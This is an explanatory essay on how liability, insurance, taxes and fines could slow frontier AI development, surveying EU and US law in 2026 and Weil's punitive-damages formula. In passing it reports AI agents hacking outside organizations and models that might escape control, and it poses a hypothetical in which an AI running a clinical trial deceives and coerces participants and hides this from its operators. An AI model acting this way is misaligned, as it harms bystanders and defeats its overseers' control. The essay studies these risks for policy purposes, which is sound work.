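# Deployment costs as a way to slow AI capability growth and encourage safer systems

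## How a cost on release could slow capability growth

Deployment costs are payments that the law attaches to putting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to use. They include damages to people the model has harmed, insurance premiums, taxes, fines, and deposits that the developer forfeits if something goes wrong. A company may change its behavior before it pays any of these, for example because it expects to lose a lawsuit. Deployment costs are usually meant to compensate victims and make companies take more care. It is less clear whether they would also slow the improvement of AI systems, because a company can keep improving models it has not released.

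### Deployment inside and outside the company

The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability growth is the rate at which the most capable systems improve, whether or not outsiders can use them. It depends heavily on research compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. The final training run of a new model uses a small part of research compute. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the share at about a tenth, based on an estimate for one laboratory in one year.

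A developer can deploy a trained model internally or externally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, or release, makes the model available to customers or the public. A developer can release a model as a paid service or publish its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

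The internal copy of a model is often more powerful than the released one. Staff may use versions that lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the company's model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper therefore argue that what a company does with its best model in private helps determine what it can sell later, and when. They also found that legal obligations apply mainly once a model is released, although the California and New York laws they examined do mention internal use.

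A cost can therefore postpone a release, or make the released model safer, while research on the next model continues as before. A tax that reduces a developer's income might instead slow its research but leave the model already on sale just as dangerous. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies whose models can do AI research to gain so much from using them privately that some may choose to cut back external deployment. A cost that falls only on release would also encourage them to do so.

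### Why charge for deployment, and how

The economic argument starts from externalities, which here are harms to people other than the developer and its customers, who therefore leave those harms out of their decisions. A customer harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor or demand compensation. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that a bystander has no such leverage, having never bought anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subjects' consent, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

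Lawmakers and courts have several ways to put the cost back on the company. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The difference matters because courts tend to ask narrow questions about care. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to check whether an AI developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at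 least if they see AI as socially useful.

The other instruments differ mostly in when the developer pays. With compulsory insurance, the developer pays a premium now to cover a possible court judgment later. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm an activity does to others, and the developer owes it whether or not harm has occurred in its own case. Posted money is a deposit the developer pays in advance and gets back if nothing goes wrong. A developer pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators can fine a company that fails to label AI-generated content.

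### Three routes to slower growth

People mean different things by slowing AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes slowing progress in general, for example through a fall in funding, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. A deployment cost could have effects similar to each of these by reducing the money available for the next model, making it profitable to work on safety, or changing when a model comes out.

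A cost on release gives a developer a reason to hold back a finished model for more tests if those tests would reduce what it expects to pay by more than it would lose from the delay. The expected saving may be small if the developer doubts that victims would win in court, or if the tests reveal little. The delay may also lose the developer more than the revenue from that period if a less cautious competitor takes its customers in the meantime, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if more testing proves necessary, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position.

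A later release slows capability growth only if the developer needs the release to continue its research, either for the income or for what it learns from users, or if the cost also applies to internal use. Unlike a tax on sales, damages can in principle apply to internal use, because a model that its developer is only testing can still hurt outsiders, as the agent incidents of 2026 showed.

A cost on release could slow development of the next model by reducing the revenue that helps fund it. Revenue attracts investment, which pays for the research compute used to develop models that earn more revenue. felipecalerof grants that a tax on deployment would slow this cycle, but considers the effect indirect and prefers limits on research compute if the goal is to control capability growth itself. Liability could also slow the cycle. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) accepts that companies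 may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors at a profit if they are liable for what those systems say and do, and welcomes that outcome.

A cost slows growth by this route only if it reduces the developer's profits, which it may not do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which one company supplies an AI model and others build products on it. In one case, making the supplier liable doesn't change anyone's profits or investment in safety, because the supplier raises its access fees to cover the liability.

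For a cost on release to slow capability growth, investors must also decline to fill any funding gap it leaves, and the developer must respond by cutting research rather than something else. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in computing costs, and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, about 70% of which it cannot cancel. These commitments make it vulnerable to a fall in revenue. But if a tax reduced customer demand, the company would still have the computing capacity and could use some of it for research. How much capability growth depends on income from released models is disputed, and these figures do not settle it.

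The remaining route is safety work, which advocates of liability care about most. A developer that must pay for harm saves money by preventing it. Weil argues that strict liability gives a developer reason to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. His examples include changes to a system's basic design, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and attempts to break a model before release. He also lists broad internal deployment as a form of testing, which is in tension with the worry that internal deployment speeds up research.

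A cost on release can encourage safer systems only if developers know of measures that reduce harm and expect to pay less if they adopt them. Negligence liability meets the second condition only up to the level of care that courts demand, because safety beyond that level doesn't lower the developer's expected payments further. Calo thinks negligence could still push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, liability directly raises spending on safety but also lowers every company's profits, leaving less to spend on safety. Which effect is larger depends on how the costs of accidents vary with safety.

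Extra spending on safety slows capability growth if it takes researchers and compute away from improving the models, but it might speed growth up if it makes the models more reliable and so easier to sell. Weil does not expect strict liability to stop the industry, because if AI is as valuable as he believes, developers will still have a strong incentive to invest after paying for all the harm they cause.

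### A release decision in numbers

Grace complains that people treat any finite economic disincentive as negligible next to the incentives to build AI, even though the two can be compared. An example with invented figures shows the comparison for the timing route.

A hypothetical developer has a finished model. Releasing it now would carry a 4% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm to outsiders. A month of further testing would cut that chance to 2% but cost the developer $60 million in revenue. The table shows what the developer would choose under three assumptions about what it would have to pay after an accident.

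| Payment if the accident happens | Expected payment, release now | Expected payment, release after tests | Saved by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no liability) | $0 | $0 | $0 | Release now |
| $5 billion (full liability) | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Wait |
| $1 billion (all it can pay) | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | Release now |

The developer waits if the delay costs less than the fall in the probability of the accident multiplied by what the developer would pay for it. Waiting lowers the probability by two percentage points and costs $60 million, so the payment has to be above $3 billion. The developer has only $1 billion, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. It has too few assets to pay for the harm it might do, so the law deters it too little. Lawsuits with uncertain outcomes also weaken deterrence. If the developer could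 pay the full $5 billion but expected victims to recover only half their losses, waiting would save it an expected $50 million, less than the cost of the delay, so it would release now.

The form of the cost matters as much as its size. Suppose that the government charges a flat tax of $150 million on any release. The developer owes the same amount whether it releases the model this month or next, so the tax gives it almost no reason to delay for testing, though it might persuade the developer not to release the model if the expected profit is small. A tax that fell after good test results would give the developer a reason to test. So would a compulsory insurance policy for the full $5 billion, if the insurer charged $200 million for the untested model and $100 million for the tested one. The insurer would need to see the tests and understand them, however. The policy would have to be compulsory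 because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes, a judgment-proof company has no interest in insuring against liabilities it will never pay.

A negligence rule delays release less reliably, because its effect depends on whether a court would regard the month of tests as part of reasonable care. If so, a developer able to pay in full saves $200 million by waiting, because after the tests it owes nothing even if the accident happens. Otherwise, the developer owes nothing whether or not it runs the tests, so it releases now.

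Real developers operate on a larger scale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, or about $60 million every eight hours. A month's delay to one of its leading models could easily cost more than $60 million. If the delay cost $600 million, even full liability for the $5 billion accident would not hold the release back; the harm would have to exceed $30 billion. But a company with Anthropic's reserves could pay $5 billion, so for the richest developers the problem in the third row begins with far larger disasters. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), warns of disasters that may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry.

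A month of tests that costs the developer $60 million does not necessarily slow research. The developer's own staff can use the model to build its successor during that month, and the developer might not have spent the lost money on experiments.

There are five competing positions on what to do with these instruments: strict liability with punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss), compulsory insurance with liability shared among companies, taxes on the release and use of powerful models, rules that apply before release, and limits on developers' liability. Their supporters disagree partly about values, but also about four factual questions: how much capability growth depends on income from released models, whether a cost delays release when developers are racing one another, whether developers respond by making their systems safer, and how similar costs affected other industries.

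## What AI developers must pay for harm as of December 2026

A frontier developer's potential liability for harm caused by its models comes mostly from general law on accidents, defective products and unfair business practices. Legislatures have also passed laws specifically on frontier AI, but the American ones mostly penalize failures to publish or report information, and their fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Members of Congress have proposed making developers pay for more kinds of harm, but Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

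### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market, or go into use, after 9 December 2026. Axios expects it to make compensation easier to get for people harmed by defective commercial AI software. The 1985 directive it replaces dealt mainly with physical goods. The new one expressly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business. This exception may cover some open-weight models (those with published weights), but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers could have trouble claiming it.

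A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including the product's ability to go on learning after release and its cybersecurity. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Because an outsider could find it very hard to prove a defect in a large AI model, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be at least likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

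Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can claim it for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The directive sets no ceiling on total compensation. The old directive let a country cap what a manufacturer paid for identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least €70 million.

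These rules would have done little for the victims of the agent incidents of 2026, who were mostly companies, universities and public bodies. An individual who loses only money cannot use the directive either. A manufacturer escapes liability if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defense. It also owes nothing if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive does not cover a model, however powerful, that a developer uses only in its American laboratories.

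The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue under national negligence rules. If a company had broken a relevant duty, such as a requirement of the AI Act, courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Claimants whom the product directive does not cover still depend on national law, which varies by country.

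The EU's AI Act sets fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €35 million, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring. For providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the maximum is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, including for withholding information it has requested. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU's AI Office has sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies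 to those incidents.

### American tort and consumer law

The United States has no federal statute that makes AI developers in general pay for harm. Victims sue mainly under state tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. If courts reject strict liability, as Calo expects, a victim has to show that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that victims would not always need to explain what went wrong inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

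It may still be unclear who should pay, because the developer, the cloud provider, the business that customized the model and the user who gave it a task could each be partly responsible. Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or who is liable for an agent that goes rogue. This uncertainty lowers what a developer expects to pay, though it could also make a cautious company hold back from deployment.

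Chatbot makers face product liability claims too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that chatbots are being treated as products rather than speech. That probably puts them outside Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But product liability is less strict in the US than in Europe. In disputes over a product's design, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable, safer design was available.

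A jury can add punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen think these would depend on whether the company knew of the danger and released the product anyway. That is a problem for companies whose chief executives have spent years warning about their own technology. The two columnists expect company lawyers to push for less candor, which would be bad for safety if outsiders learned less about the risks.

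Someone harmed by a model in internal testing can also sue, but would still have to prove negligence. Many states do not let victims of negligence recover purely financial losses.

Governments can also sue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both serve as a basis for holding AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under state consumer law and common law, and wants the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be personally liable. Bot Mutiny reports that eight states brought a separate action against OpenAI in October 2026.

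Private claims can cost AI developers far more than any fine in an American AI law. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors and publishers, which VandeHei and Allen call the largest copyright settlement in history. The case concerned how the company had obtained books for training, so the settlement raised the cost of developing models rather than releasing them.

### State laws on frontier AI

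Before passing its current law, California's legislature passed a harsher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. If a violation led to harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. A developer that used $1 billion of computing power to train a model would have risked a $100 million penalty for a first violation. The maximum penalty would have grown with the scale of training, even if the model earned little. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

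Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that complies owes nothing under SB 53 if its model causes a disaster, so victims would have to rely on tort law.

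New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

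States also have narrower laws for particular products. New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user, requires a protocol for users in crisis and reminders that the companion is not human. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Only New York's attorney general can enforce the law, whereas California's equivalent, SB 243, may let users sue, including in class actions.

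### The fines against revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day. The table shows how long the company would take to bring in revenue equal to the largest fines at that rate.

| Law | In force from | What triggers payment | Maximum | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited uses | August 2025 | Selling or using a banned kind of system | 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher | About 26 days |
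| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | Breaking the rules for models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | About 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Failing to report or publish, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | 23 minutes for $3 million |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The same, or not following the company's own plan | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
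| New York companion law | November 2025 | Missing crisis protocol or reminders | $15,000 a day | 7 seconds |
| EU Product Liability Directive | December 2026 | Harm to an individual from a defective product on the market or in use | No limit | Depends on the harm |
| American tort law | Long-standing | Harm at any stage | No general limit | Depends on the harm |

The European figures are based on Anthropic earning at its third-quarter rate for a whole year, which would make a 3% fine about $2 billion. The Commission would use the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would pay a smaller share of its current revenue. States could fine a developer several times for separate violations. Even so, a $1 million fine could hardly change a decision about when to release a leading model.

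The state laws might matter more for the evidence they produce than for their fines. A developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it gives any later plaintiff a good argument that it was negligent, which would raise its expected damages by much more than the fine. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little in their plans.

None of these laws charges a developer simply for releasing a model, as a release tax would. The EU directive can apply only after a model is released, or at least used commercially in the EU, which gives developers some reason to keep a risky model in the laboratory. Tort law doesn't create the same incentive because it can also cover harm from internal use. SB 53 falls between the two. Its publication duties apply when a developer releases a model, but large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries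 to the state. A developer that kept its best model in-house could avoid most of the European costs and much of the paperwork in California.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

Several proposals would settle who can sue a developer and for what. The oldest is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in autumn 2025. It would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025), which on this point is a negligence standard. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law even if the harm came earlier (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD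 Act*), so it would also cover harm from models already on the market.

Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, written with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. Ohm told the September hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use against AI companies because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉安庭, 2026) gives the fullest account of the proposed changes. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

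The test for developer liability is close to negligence, although Hawley had earlier spoken of liability for "reckless" design, which is harder to prove. As 葉安庭 describes it, the test also applies before release. A developer could be liable if its agent broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability.

Hawley and Murphy announced this bill on 1 October, but reports differ on whether they have formally introduced it. Roll Call described it as "upcoming" early that day, before the senators announced it in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. By the evening, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

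Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, released her own draft bill on 7 October. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the bystanders in Weil's argument, to sue AI developers, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan had worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on an earlier draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June. That draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

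Senate negotiators have discussed a similar bargain. Their bill would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). In mid-September they had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block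 unsafe models*).

Blocking a release under the bill could cost a developer far more than a $3 million fine, because the developer would earn nothing from the model while the block lasted. But the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Depending on its wording, it could remove some of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Whether developers faced higher costs overall would depend on how readily the government blocked releases.

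President Trump's administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that liability under current law would work better, Eastland reports. On 29 September 2026 AI executives signed a safety accord at the White House that calls for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call. The accord requires no payment from a company that breaks it. Ten days later the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen to those that failed to.

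The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and they want to regulate the AI industry. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted on 12 November that Congress had so far not done so. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

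### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

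California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. They can win an injunction or the return of money that the defendant wrongly took, but not damages. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint challenges. Two involve development, namely using AI systems to improve themselves and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares.

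To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, according to ABC News. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from an association of doctors in 2023, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement. It would be considerably harder to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry's research because of disasters that have not happened. The plaintiffs rely partly on statements by the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

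An injunction against development would slow capability growth directly, rather than through a company's revenue or its fear of future damages. In September, Florida requested a similar order, asking the judge in its case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume once it had added safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled on the request, and the pause may have had other causes.

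Developers can also face lawsuits for agreeing to slow down. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the users regard as an illegal restraint on competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Private plaintiffs who win under federal antitrust law can recover three times their losses. A developer that would delay a release only if its competitors did the same has to consider that risk.

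## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Most people who sue an American AI developer today have to prove that it was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would drop that requirement for advanced AI. He would also have juries add punitive damages when a small accident suggested that the developer had risked a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he predicts that companies facing both rules would invest more in alignment and would train and deploy more capable systems more slowly.

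### Paying for harm despite taking care

American law already imposes strict liability for some activities that put bystanders at risk. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must compensate a passer-by hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must compensate the neighbor it bites, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that creating powerful AI systems that nobody properly understands is also abnormally dangerous. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would hold frontier developers strictly liable, but only for disasters, such as those that kill at least 100 people.

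Under negligence, the victim has to identify something the developer should have done and didn't. Weil imagines that a developer fine-tunes a model, hires people to try to break its safeguards and runs the usual evaluations before release. A user then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

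This gap matters more for AI than for most products because nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe. If no known precaution would have prevented an accident, the victim can't blame the developer for leaving one out. A victim who does find an omission must also prove that it caused the injury. If the developer skipped a round of tests, for example, the victim would have to show that the tests would probably have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm, but not what would have happened if the developer had been more careful.

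The fullest reply is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. He points out that courts often relax the rules on causation once a victim has shown clear negligence. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He also wants judges to let a jury infer negligence from an egregious malfunction, such as a model stealing money or urging a user to commit suicide. The judge could even require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. These changes would bring negligence close to strict liability for the crudest failures, but they would not help a victim if the developer could show that it had done everything anyone knew how to do.

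### How much of a risky activity to do

Another economic argument for strict liability is that it can influence how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that either rule can produce the right amount of care. But where only the injurer's behavior affects the risk, strict liability also produces the right amount of the activity, and negligence does not.

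The proof is short. Suppose that a company does something s times, which brings it a total benefit of b(s). Each time, it spends x on care and does expected harm of h(x) to strangers. Society gains most when the company maximizes

b(s) − s × (x + h(x)).

Under strict liability, this is also the company's profit, because the company pays for the harm. It therefore chooses the best amount of both care and activity. Under negligence, a company that takes the care courts require, x*, pays for no harm, so it maximizes b(s) − s × x* instead. The remaining harm, h(x*), doesn't affect its decision, so it expands its activity past the point where doing more causes more harm than good.

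In an invented example, a developer can offer a model in five markets. After paying for every reasonable precaution, it would make profits of $90 million, $70 million, $50 million, $30 million and $10 million in the five markets. In each one, the model would still do an expected $40 million of harm to bystanders. Under negligence, the developer enters all five, making $250 million while doing $200 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it enters only the first three. Its profit before damages falls to $210 million, but the expected harm falls to $120 million, so the net gain rises from $50 million to $90 million.

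For a driver, the amount of activity is roughly the number of miles driven. For a frontier developer, it could include whether the company trains a model, releases it, lets it act without supervision, or runs thousands more copies of it internally. Of these choices, not training a model slows capability growth most directly.

Weil doesn't expect courts applying negligence to examine such choices, so he wants developers to examine them themselves. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that if a company thinks deploying a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, it should wait, perhaps for six months, for better tools for understanding what happens inside the model.

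Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can cover these decisions too, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges tolerate unnecessary driving because society does, but he sees no such tolerance for releasing a dangerous AI system. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all said that their precautions were reasonable.

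He is probably right about models so dangerous that nobody should release them, but Shavell's argument matters for other models. If a jury decides that a model's benefits justified the remaining risk, the developer owes nothing when an accident happens, so it has no financial reason to release the model to fewer people or wait for a safer version.

But the argument also assumes that the developer receives all the benefits. In the example, the fourth market would be worth entering if it also gave other people more than $10 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for. Ramakrishnan believes that general-purpose models produce many such benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would reward these benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. But a general subsidy wouldn't necessarily change how a model behaves. As Ramakrishnan notes,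 a developer liable for every overdose would still have a reason to make its model refuse ordinary questions about medicine, however large the subsidy.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. No developer could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Strict liability alone therefore does little to prevent such disasters.

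Weil's solution is to make the developer pay punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from the people in charge. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The system has acted against its operators' wishes, and the operators could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

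Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. He also supposes that a jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, which would be split among the participants as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million.

He gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

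S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive award to the victim.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the system.
- CP is the harm that this victim suffered.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
- EP is an elasticity, which measures how far catastrophic risk falls when the developer reduces this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
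- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

CT has to be the harm expected in advance, not the harm that happened. Weil defines it that way, but he also suggests that juries could estimate how much harm the system has done, and his clinical trial example implies the same. Using that estimate would undercharge the developer. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, a developer that had to pay $2 billion afterwards would expect in advance to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

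Another invented example shows how the formula avoids this. A model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, so N is $10 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of compensable harm, so CT is $5 million. If the accident happens, the victims' $50 million of harm is ten times CT. There is only one kind of accident, so EP equals EA, and the victims' punitive damages are ten times N, or $100 billion. Before release, the developer therefore faces a 10% chance of paying $100 billion. That is an expected cost of $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

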